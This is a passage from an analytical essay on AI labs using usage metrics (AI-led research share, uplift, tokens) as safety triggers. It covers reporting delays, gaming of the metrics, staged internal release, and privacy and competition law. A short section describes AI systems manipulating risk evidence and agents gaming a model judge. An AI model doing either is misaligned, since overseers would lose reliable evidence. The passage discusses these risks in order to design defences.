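The delay starts before anyone collects data, because staff need time to learn what a new model can do. Anthropic's code output jumped to 5.8 times the baseline in the first quarter of 2026, which Kwa connects with the arrival of Mythos Preview. Output per person rose by another 38% in the following quarter. Newer models may explain some of that rise, but part of it probably came from people getting better at using the model they already had. Measurements from a model's first weeks will tend to understate its effect.

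A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect. If a lab doubles its pace from a baseline of 15.5 index points a year, it gains about 1.3 extra points a month. When scores can be off by four points, the extra progress takes about three months to exceed the error. In spring 2026, Todd still thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress was accelerating, though METR's November estimate dates the faster period from October 2025. Published estimates were still changing that autumn, and Mowshowitz notes that they went from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 times the old pace in roughly six weeks.

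Collecting and analyzing the data can be fairly quick. Anthropic took the tasks for its AI-led share from July records and, as IT之家 reported, published the August figure in mid-September.

Publication and review take longer. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering events up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. The August report covered late February to July 15 and appeared on August 14, using the full 30 days. A change in early March could therefore have taken more than five months to appear in a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems like "quite a while".

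METR published its review of the report's misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the automated research section on November 5. Outsiders therefore learned 113 days after the coverage date that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR's earlier review, which covered the February report and Claude Opus 4.6, came out on May 8, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside four companies, came out on May 19, about nine weeks after the assessment ended on March 16.

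Building the safeguard can be the slowest step. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap gives dates for two ambitious security projects that the company had begun by April 2. Anthropic moved the deadline for their first phase from May 15 to September 30, and reported on October 19 that it had broadly met the goals. After six and a half months it had prototypes, including a system that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights. For the other project, a mock-up of research under extreme security, it had not focused on the corresponding physical controls.

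The roadmap sets targets of January 1, 2027 for comprehensively monitoring AI development and July 1, 2027 for broadly hardening security. Anthropic thought its models might reach the research threshold "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have met most of its goals by then. It made its determination on November 10, seven weeks before the monitoring target and almost eight months before the security target. Because the determination depended on models that Anthropic expected, it may still be able to use some of that time.

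These periods can overlap because a lab can start building before outside reviewers finish. The total delay is therefore the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it.

### How far below the line to act

Suppose an indicator doubles every *d* months and the total delay is *L* months. By the time the safeguards are ready, the indicator will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d). The lab should therefore act at

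action level = threshold ÷ 2^(L/d)

The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If the February figure is taken as 1%, the share grew 26-fold in six months, doubling about every 1.3 months. Suppose the lab wants safeguards working by the time AI leads 50% of research, and the total delay is three months. At that rate, the share would grow by a factor of about 5.1 during the delay, so the lab should act when it reaches 50 ÷ 5.1, or about 10%.

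Exponential growth cannot last here, because the share would pass 100% within about eleven weeks of the August figure. An S-shaped curve stays below 100%. On the simplest such curve, the odds p/(1 − p), rather than the share p, grow by a constant factor over equal periods. The odds rose from 0.010 to 0.35 in six months, or about 35-fold, which is equivalent to 5.9-fold every three months. At a share of 50% the odds are 1, so three months earlier they would be 1 ÷ 5.9, or 0.17. The lab should therefore act when the share reaches about 15%.

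The table gives the action level for other delays, and adds a straight line through the same two figures.

| Total delay | Exponential | S-shaped | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| 3 months | 10% | 15% | 38% |
| 6 months | 2% | 3% | 25% |

Two data points are not enough to show which column is right, because all three curves pass through both. The February figure is also only an upper limit. If the true February share was 0.5%, the action levels for a three-month delay fall to 7% on the exponential curve and 11% on the S-shaped one. If most of the rise came in a single jump when a new model arrived, there is no steady doubling time to extrapolate. One more monthly figure would have made it much easier to tell the curves apart, since they predict 45%, 39% and 30% for September.

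Shortening the delay also makes the choice of curve less important. With a one-month delay, the three action levels are within 17 percentage points of each other, and all are high enough to measure. If the lab needs three months to gather evidence and then six and a half to build a safeguard, the action level falls below 0.5% on both the exponential and S-shaped curves, and no survey of tasks could reliably distinguish that from zero. A lab has to start work on safeguards that take this long according to a fixed schedule, without waiting for a trigger.

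Researcher uplift needs a small change to the formula because its starting point is 1, not 0. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast coding automation by extrapolating the doubling time of uplift minus 1. The same idea gives

action level = 1 + (threshold − 1) ÷ 2^(L/d)

In Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 5.3 doubles capability progress. If the excess over 1 doubles every six months, a lab with a one-year delay should act when uplift reaches 1 + 4.3 ÷ 4, or about 2.1. The unadjusted formula would give 1.3 for the same delay and 0.66 for an 18-month delay, which would mean AI was slowing people down.

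Both versions assume that growth continues at its past rate. Recent forecasts have erred in the dangerous direction by expecting progress to be too slow. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers to arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. A lab that uses the formula should therefore try the shortest doubling time it finds plausible as well as its best estimate.

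### Growth in compute

A trigger can also come late because it leaves out part of what speeds up research, such as growth in compute. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reaches 3.52, so research is moving about five times as fast before a trigger set at a twofold contribution from AI alone goes off. Kwa adds that an uplift of about 3.5 basically requires AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

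The timing differs just as much. Suppose uplift starts at 2.83, Kwa's basic estimate for the second quarter of 2026, and both uplift and compute grow steadily to the levels in his example. The combined speedup passes 2 within about three months, while AI's own contribution takes the full two years to do so.

The fivefold figure probably overstates how much faster models would improve. Labs were already adding compute and staff every year before AI helped much, and Cotra argues that they needed this growth to maintain the pace of progress as good ideas became harder to find. Some of the eightfold increase would therefore only maintain that pace. Even so, a lab could be moving much faster than it would infer from its trigger.

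Anthropic's current wording avoids most of this problem because it covers the overall pace of progress. A usage trigger based on uplift doesn't avoid it, so a lab could add a second trigger based on overall pace, whatever the cause, for safeguards that depend on speed. For example, if new models arrive twice as fast, evaluators have half as long to test each one, even if the speedup came only from buying more chips.

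### Forecasts and early-warning levels

A threshold that counts expected progress lets a lab act before the data arrive. Anthropic used this option in November, but its policy does not specify how likely or how imminent a doubling must be. A more precise rule would require action once the lab's estimated chance of crossing the threshold within the next *L* months exceeds a stated percentage. Staff could record the forecasts each month, and an auditor could later check how often they came true.

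Early-warning levels reduce the need for forecasting. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one for research at the automation of entry-level work, but its current policy has no such lower level. METR treats the existing threshold itself as an early warning, so a model can cross it while catastrophic risk is still low.

The lowest level should start the work that takes longest. In the example of the AI-led share, the lab could start building new security systems and measuring monthly at 10%. At 25%, it could add human reviewers and bring in outside experts, which takes weeks. At 50%, everything would have to be working. The common limits on pretraining loss that Kaplan discusses are structured similarly, with each tied to a milestone in oversight.

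### Limited internal release

A lab can also hold back a new model while it collects evidence. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. That rule does not stop the whole company from using the model during those 30 days.

In a staged release, the lab would instead give the model to a random 5% of its research teams for four weeks, with limited permissions, while the others kept the old one. It would compare the two groups on how often agents succeeded at tasks of similar difficulty, how often people had to step in, and how many actions the monitors blocked. The lab would give the model to everyone only if the results stayed below limits it had set beforehand, or if the safeguards for the next level were ready. A staged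 release takes at least as long as other measurements, but most of the lab's research does not speed up in the meantime.

If the new model would raise everyone's output by 20%, keeping it from 95% of staff for four weeks would lose the lab a modest 0.95 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.76 weeks of its normal output, or about four working days. If the model would double output, the lab would lose 3.8 weeks, so it would be under the most pressure to skip the trial for the models that most need one.

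A small trial can miss effects that appear only at scale. Five per cent of teams will not overload code reviewers, and those teams may not learn the model's best uses in four weeks. The lab should therefore keep measuring after it widens access and be able to narrow access again. A misaligned model could also do damage during the trial, so the first users should not have access to training systems or security controls.

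### Continuous monitoring

If a lab's logs feed its indicators automatically, collection and analysis can take days. Review can also be faster if assessors already work inside the lab. Anthropic plans to have embedded assessors track measures such as the AI-led share. AI can shorten some of the safety work. Anthropic compared an automated system for finding jailbreaks with its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

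Monitoring should also cover whether safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. A daily count of unfiltered chats, sent to someone outside the responsible team, would reveal such a gap much sooner than a report every few months.

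Frequent checks produce more false alarms, though. If random error gives each weekly reading a 2% chance of falsely crossing the line, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65%. Requiring two high readings in a row reduces that chance to about 2% and delays a real alarm by only one week. This works for errors that vary from week to week, but not for lasting ones, such as a model judge that always passes bad work.

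### False alarms against late ones

Suppose a needless safeguard costs *F*, and having a necessary one too late costs *M*. If *p* is the probability that the lab will need the safeguard, acting is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, or

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If acting late is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the lab should act at a probability of 5%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait until the probability passes 50%.

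For example, METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index was rising at 1.9 times its old rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval is read as a rough statement of probability, there was about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. At those odds, a safeguard was worth starting if starting it late would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as starting it needlessly. Waiting for the central estimate to pass 2 would make sense only for safeguards where the two harms are about equal.

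Better logs and tighter security easily pass this test. They cost money and cause some inconvenience, but they remain useful even if the alarm was false, and a lab cannot take back model weights once they are stolen. A pause in training is harder to justify early, since a company could lose its position over a false alarm. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. One executive argued against unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

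When a single trigger has heavy consequences, a lab has a strong reason to set the threshold high, demand near-certainty or abandon the rule. If the lab attaches less burdensome safeguards to earlier triggers, it can more easily tolerate being wrong about them. It can then save its strictest measures for stronger evidence, provided it has already built whatever those measures require.

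## How the numbers can be gamed or distorted

If a usage figure decides whether a lab has to add safeguards, people have a reason to influence it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart argued that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. The popular version of this idea, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target (Roytburg, 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). For example, token use tends to rise as people do more work with AI, but if a company ranks its staff by token use, they can raise the count without doing more work.

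### Who gains from which number

A lab benefits from a low figure when a high one would force it to delay a model or pay for security, and from a high figure when it is selling products or shares. Anthropic had both incentives in autumn 2026, when it was telling investors about a 45-fold rise in code output while judging whether its research had crossed a safety threshold. The two incentives don't cancel out, because a lab can show investors one measure and base its safety decision on another. A company is also legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has a reason to disclose bad news there.

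Other companies also benefit from high usage. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all invested heavily in the technology they urge their employees to use. As of May 2026, the rise in Anthropic's valuation made up nearly half of the profits in Amazon's most recent results.

Staff benefit from high usage figures if managers reward AI use, but they may also fear that they will lose their jobs if they show what AI can do. The same person might run an agent overnight to raise their token count, then say in a survey that AI is little help with real work.

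### What happened when companies rewarded AI use

A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by token use, and Fortune (2026) reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. In *The Pulse*, Gergely estimates that this cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or perhaps upwards of $100 million after discounts, much of it for work with no purpose. A Microsoft engineer told him they asked AI questions that the documentation already answered and had it prototype features that nobody planned to build. An Amazon employee admitted to 404 Media that they cheated on an AI leaderboard after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

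Gaming can also look like a growth trend. Engineers at Salesforce could look up any colleague's spending on AI, and many aimed to spend slightly more than average. If everyone spends 5% more than last month's average, the average rises by 80% in a year even if the work doesn't change.

The best measurement of the effect comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send an internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The researchers had the text and time of every query. Only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant before the rule, and another 31.2% tried it in the first month after. But 12% of active users sent exactly 200 queries, 95% sent no more than 220, and activity surged towards the end of each month. About 31% of queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

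The company later halved the target. Its branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut use by 29 queries per person per month, or 30%. Repeats and off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall, so useful queries fell by only about three. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%. As a measure of reliance on AI, the query count would have greatly exaggerated the decline.

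The 31% figure may be too low, because the Microsoft engineer's pointless questions would have passed as work.

Amazon's engineering leaders call token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" but say they correlate well with the results that matter (memo published by Terkowitz, 2026, in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). Uber's technology chief, by contrast, could find no stable relationship between AI spending and output, according to Matusov's *The Five Stages of AI Maturity in Engineering Organizations*.

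Even if Amazon is right, a correlation is not enough for a usage trigger. Suppose one team uses 100 million tokens and finishes 10 projects, while another uses 200 million and finishes 20. If both then use 50% more tokens without finishing more projects, tokens still correlate perfectly with projects, but total usage has risen by half. A manager comparing the teams could ignore this increase, but it would distort a trigger that depends on the total.

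Fortune reports that OpenAI also has a leaderboard for employees. This is a reason to check for waste before treating the company's agent hours or spending as evidence of faster research, though it doesn't show that its researchers inflate their use.

### Six ways to move a figure

A lab can change a figure without publishing anything false. Suppose it must strengthen its safeguards once AI leads 50% of its research tasks, and last month AI led 520 of 1,000 tasks (52%).

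The lab could redefine "AI-led" to exclude tasks where a person read the result before anyone used it. If that rules out 60 tasks, the AI-led share falls to 46%. Sometimes what a unit measures changes even though its definition stays the same. Google has cited token volumes to investors as a sign of adoption, but The Decoder notes that the extra tokens used by reasoning models inflated the totals.

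Changing the denominator can have the same effect. If the lab starts counting 100 administrative tasks as research, and AI leads 20 of them, the share becomes 540 out of 1,100, or 49%.

The lab could also move work to an affiliate or contractor. If it moves 100 tasks, 90 of them led by AI, the AI-led share of its remaining tasks falls to 430 out of 900, or 48%, although the same research gets done. New York's revenue test covers affiliates, but a lab's own metric might not.

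Measured growth depends on the baseline year. If engineers merged an average of 100 lines of code a day in 2024, 200 in 2025 and 600 now, output has risen sixfold since 2024 but only threefold since 2025. A lab could report the sixfold rise to investors but use the 2025 baseline for its safety threshold, which would keep it below a trigger set at a fourfold rise.

If a trigger covers only some teams, a lab can stay below it by withholding a tool from those teams. Suppose a lab surveys its researchers but gives its strongest agent only to an infrastructure group outside the survey. It could report an uplift of 2 while that group has an uplift of 4. A staged release also keeps a new model from most staff, but in that case the lab measures the people who have the model.

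A lab can also stop publishing the data. If the AI-led share rises from 40% to 44% to 48% and the lab then stops reporting it, outsiders won't know if it passes 50%. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta's leaderboard lasted days after the press exposed it, and that Amazon restricted who could see usage statistics for whole teams. Both companies had good reason to stop encouraging waste, but anyone relying on those figures would have lost them.

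A lab can weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold instead of changing the figure. GovAI compared Anthropic's policies and found that version 3.0 turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

### Honest revision or a moved line

Some changes to a metric are improvements. Amazon now favours normalised deployments, a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). This redefinition makes the figure harder to inflate. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, arguing that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. It also said its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

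A lab might revise how a figure is defined only because of which side of the threshold it falls on. Outsiders can't observe that, but they can check the timing of the revision, whether the lab's revisions always make the trigger harder to set off, and whether the lab published the latest figure under both the old and new definitions.

Anthropic made its research threshold harder to meet in July 2026. The April baseline was the rate of progress it would expect without AI, and in July it added its fastest earlier rate of progress to that baseline. The new wording took effect a week before the coverage date of the August risk report. The unredacted version of that report put the acceleration at a factor of just under two.

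A suspicious reader might conclude that Anthropic moved the threshold as it got close to crossing it. Suppose its models were improving by 29.5 index points a year, their fastest earlier rate was 15.5, and the rate without AI would now be only 12 because research had become harder. The April wording compares the current rate with the rate without AI, so the acceleration is about 2.5, which is over the threshold. Under the July wording, which uses the fastest earlier rate instead, it is 1.9, which is below it.

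On a more charitable reading, Anthropic corrected a definition that did not match its purpose. The company published a marked-up copy of the changes and explained that steady or slowing progress was never the danger it meant. The added baseline is also easier to check because it is a rate Anthropic observed. Zinner reports that in November the company said it had met the threshold under the stricter wording.

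That decision makes deliberate evasion less likely, although crossing the threshold required Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already planning. The July change may still have delayed the crossing by months. Anthropic could show whether it did by publishing its August estimate under both wordings.

### When AI produces the evidence

As a lab approaches a threshold for automated research, AI will likely do more of the measuring. Models already classify research tasks and judge whether agents completed them. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence in that case.

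The evidence can be wrong even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. If training rewards agents for work that a model judge approves, they may learn to produce work that only looks good to that judge. A second judge helps less if it is a version of the same model. Two judges that each miss 10% of failures will both miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones.

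Gong and colleagues took useful precautions when they used a language model to classify employees' queries. Three people labelled a random sample of 1,000 queries, and the researchers compared the model's labels with the majority label. Agreement was 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers also did not show the model each query's date or the target in force at the time. A lab could similarly avoid telling its judge which model did the work or how close the lab was to a trigger.

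The lab should also use evidence that its agents cannot edit, such as billing records held by its finance staff. People should choose the samples for human review, because an AI system that selects its own evidence could leave out the failures.

### Benchmarks, car emissions and hospital queues

Benchmarks are usually easier to game than usage data. A lab can raise a score by training on similar tasks, or lower it by giving the model poor instructions. A low score can also be an accident. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Kaplan warned that a lab can easily make even pretraining loss look worse.

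Usage is harder to fake when somebody has to pay for it, as Meta did for its wasted tokens. A lab that genuinely reduces its usage has to give up tools that speed up its work. But changing a definition takes almost no money or effort. Raw records of computing and payments are therefore harder to fake than test scores, but the shares and speed factors that a lab calculates from those records may not be.

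Car emissions tests have shown a similar gap between test results and real use. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. To pass a test under those conditions, Volkswagen would have needed cleaner cars.

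English hospitals, however, gamed a measure of real work. In the 2000s the government told emergency departments to admit, or treat and discharge, nearly all patients within four hours. Waits fell, but departures bunched just before the four-hour mark, much as the Chinese company's queries bunched at 200. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described in 2006 how some patients had to wait in ambulances outside, where the four-hour clock had not started. The health service later ruled that the clock starts at most 15 minutes after an ambulance arrives. A lab can likewise tie its metric to events the measured team doesn't control, such as an agent's first use of the company's computing cluster.

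### Defences

Ideally, a lab should define its metric before it knows the result. The definition should cover each way the figure could be gamed or distorted.

| Change to guard against | What to settle or publish in advance |
|---|---|
| New definition | Written rules, with figures under both definitions for several periods after any change |
| New denominator | Both counts, as well as the ratio |
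| New baseline | A named period and its actual figures |
| Work moved elsewhere | A rule that includes affiliates and contractors |
| Tool withheld from measured teams | Separate results for everyone with access to the strongest model |
| Series stopped | A publication schedule, with a review if a figure is missing |

Anthropic's objection to fixing tests in advance also applies to metrics, since any definition can become outdated. A lab could freeze its definitions for a year at a time and apply revisions only to later periods. Precise rules also make small failures visible. Because its policy set a three-month testing interval, Anthropic could report in 2024 that one round of tests had finished three days late.

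Using several indicators makes gaming harder, especially if they tend to err in different directions. Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because each can make up for weaknesses in others. For example, staff surveys tend to overstate uplift, while trials understate it if people keep the tasks where AI helps most out of them. Moving work to a contractor lowers the share of a lab's work led by AI but raises its spending on contractors.

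The chance of missing a threshold also depends on how the lab combines its indicators. Suppose all three indicators are truly above their thresholds, but each has an independent 10% chance of giving a falsely low reading. If the rule requires all three to be above, the chance that it fails to trigger is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If any one is enough, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The second rule produces more false alarms, so it suits a review or a safeguard that takes little effort better than a pause in development. The errors may not be independent, since a new definition of "researcher" could lower all three indicators at once.

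A public change log lets outsiders see when the rules changed. Anthropic's policy requires one, and the company provides marked-up copies of its recent minor revisions. Its list of versions has no marked-up copy of version 3.0, the complete rewrite from February 2026, so readers had to compare the texts themselves. A log for usage triggers should also cover the definitions behind each metric, such as who counts as an engineer, because these can change while the policy stays the same.

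If labs publish the raw series, outsiders can recalculate the result and look for suspicious patterns. A chart of how many people sent each number of queries would have shown the bunching at the Chinese company, which an average of 200 queries per person would not. An AI-led share that stayed at 48% or 49% for months under a 50% trigger would also be worth investigating.

A lab should also avoid rewarding staff for the figures it uses as triggers. Leaderboards distort the data, although DORA acknowledges that they can encourage hesitant developers to try AI. Shopify renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are doing with their tokens. When someone's spending spikes, the company cuts off their access until they confirm that the spike was deliberate. These checks have caught runaway agents and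 exposed bugs in Shopify's systems, both of which would otherwise have counted as AI use.

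## Privacy and trade secrets

Many defences against gaming require a lab to record or publish more data, such as raw series, separate results for each team, or individual engineers' spending. This puts privacy at risk, because customers put medical, legal and business details into the conversations that a lab analyses, and internal usage records can show how employees spend their working hours. The lab also has secrets to protect, because competitors could work out its research plans from its compute and staffing figures.

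### How Clio analyses conversations

Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without anyone reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the main steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
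2. Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.

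If thousands of people ask for help with their taxes, an analyst using Clio might see a cluster called "Help with tax returns" and its size, but none of the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a single person or a small group, such as a 15-person business. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a lab could afford to do it every day.

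The Economic Index now uses continuous daily samples instead of a single week's data. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic also linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' use of Claude, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. To protect privacy, it merged occupations that had few respondents with similar ones.

The same method can help outsiders measure uplift. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations without seeing any of them. METR's early results suggest that newer models save users more time.

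When Claude classifies conversations that nobody can read, mistakes are hard to catch. Anthropic withheld the results of one question from a team at Oxford because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. A lab that bases a usage trigger on these classifications should first test its questions on conversations that people have agreed to let it read.

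### What can still leak

Removing names from usage data still leaves many clues about the user. In its study of coding sessions, Anthropic could infer the user's occupation about 70% of the time from signals such as file names, documents and vocabulary.

Published totals can also reveal a suppressed figure. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. The remaining conversation must have had high frustration, even if the system suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic considers this a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person or group.

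Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private details from up to 65% of invented medical chats, though from far fewer in large samples. Anthropic thinks a similar attack on the live system is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, and doubt that safeguards without a mathematical guarantee will be enough.

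Some analyses are not anonymous. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that the company runs a separate version of Clio for safety work, and that a small number of authorised staff can link its results to individual accounts. A trigger that leads to action against particular users needs this version, but an anonymous analysis is enough for one that tracks general trends.

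### Customers missing from the data

Business contracts often limit what a lab may do with customers' conversations. The original Clio study left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, as did the 2026 pilot. The pilot's Claude Code sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The Economic Index, by contrast, includes totals for API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic.

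Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* covers consumers' personal use. Anthropic is the data controller for that use, which in law means it decides how and why to use personal data. When a business buys AI services, the business is typically the controller, and the lab may use the data only as the contract allows.

These gaps matter most for specialised dangers. If biotechnology firms moved their design work to Claude, much of it would probably happen on business accounts, and a study of consumer conversations would miss it. A lab could negotiate the right to collect narrow totals from these customers, such as the number of firms using a model for protein design, without analysing what they are designing.

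### Monitoring employees

A lab has more access to its employees' data than to its customers', and employees are less free to refuse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed time-tracking software could worry staff, since it has to observe each researcher's screen to calculate averages.

Labs already hold a lot of this information. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the study's sources as personnel records, agent logs, calendars, Slack threads and interview scorecards. Managers who push people to use AI can make them feel watched even without tracking software, according to Anthropic research covered in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026).

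In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring staff, tell them about it and collect only necessary data. Employees' consent rarely counts as a lawful basis because they can't easily refuse. Employers usually have to assess the risks before they start and show that their interest in monitoring outweighs the intrusion. In December 2024, France's data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance, including software that recorded inactivity and took regular screenshots.

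German employers with a works council need its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The EU AI Act classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, which is a good reason not to use time-tracking software to score individuals.

US law gives employers more freedom. Federal law restricts intercepting communications, with broad exceptions for consent and ordinary business use. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, employees of large companies can ask to see, correct or delete much of the personal data their employer holds. Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025) covers US staff, and its *Employee Candidate Privacy Notice* (2025) covers the UK and EU.

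A lab could reduce the intrusion by having each person's computer classify their activity, delete the screen images immediately and send only weekly totals to a central system. The lab should also bar managers from using the data in performance reviews.

Even an average can reveal one person's data. Suppose a ten-person team spends an average of 40% of its time coding. One person leaves, the others work as before, and the average falls to 36%. Anyone who sees both figures can calculate that the person who left spent 10 × 40 − 9 × 36 = 76% of their time coding.

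### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guards against this kind of calculation by adding random noise to published figures. It guarantees that changing one person's data alters the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

In a yes-or-no survey, one person's answer can change the number of yes answers by at most one. The standard method adds noise from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε people. In a survey of n people, the percentage therefore typically shifts by

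shift in percentage points = 100 × √2 ÷ (ε × n)

With ε = 1 and 16 people, the shift is about 9 points. If five of the 16 say yes, the true figure is 31%, but the published figure could easily be 22% or 40%. With 130 people, the shift is only about 1 point, much smaller than the error of about 4 points from surveying a random sample of that size.

These figures are for a single count. Each additional count reveals a little more about the same people, and in the simplest accounting the privacy parameters of the counts add up. If a lab wants to publish monthly results and keep the total for the year at ε = 1, each month gets only 1/12. The noise is 12 times as large, or about 13 points for 130 people. This is a problem for the frequent monitoring that an early trigger needs, unless the lab surveys a much larger group. With 2,000 people, the monthly noise would be less than 1 point.

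A lab should add noise only to the figures it publishes. If it also used the noisy figures to decide whether it had crossed a threshold, the noise could cause a false trigger or a missed one.

Differential privacy is harder to apply to Clio because Clio produces written descriptions as well as counts. Annamalai and colleagues tested a similar system with this guarantee and found that it resisted their attack much better. However, they note that such systems lose a lot of useful detail, such as some of the topics people discuss.

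### What secrecy protects

Differential privacy hides one person's contribution to a total, but a lab may want to hide the total itself. According to Chan and colleagues, figures on compute use reveal how a company's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. Many frontier labs stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024. Detailed data on how researchers spend their time can reveal priorities and weaknesses, and a list of team goals can reveal the research strategy directly. Headcount is less sensitive because outsiders can already estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn.

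Changes in a lab's internal usage data can reveal more to a competitor than the totals. Suppose a lab triples its experiments on one training method in a month, gives the project a fifth of its research compute and transfers 20 people to it. A competitor who saw those figures would learn that the method looked promising, without paying for the failed experiments that led to it.

Secrecy can also protect a lab from embarrassment. Chan and colleagues note that publishing defects in AI-generated work could raise safety concerns, and reports of AI subverting research could undermine confidence in a company's products. Embarrassment is a poor reason to keep this information from a regulator, though incident details may need protection if they expose a security weakness.

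### Sharing among competitors

Labs that exchange these figures directly may also break competition law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can help companies coordinate. Sharing recent figures and future plans from named companies carries the most risk. An agreement to delay new models once a shared indicator passes a threshold would also be a problem because it would limit what the companies sell.

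Until 2023, US agencies recognised a "safety zone" for some information exchanges. It required a third party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter of any total. Frontier AI labs would have struggled to meet these conditions because so few companies do most frontier AI development. Data that old would also arrive too late for many triggers, since the share of a lab's work led by AI can grow several-fold in three months. Reporting to a regulator carries much less risk if the regulator does not pass one lab's figures to another.

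Industry totals hide individual companies' figures only if enough companies contribute. Suppose three labs use 40, 50 and 10 units of research compute, and a regulator publishes the total of 100. The first lab can subtract its own 40 and learn that the other two used 60. If it knows that the third lab is small, it has a good estimate for the second. With only two labs, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

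### Who should see which figures

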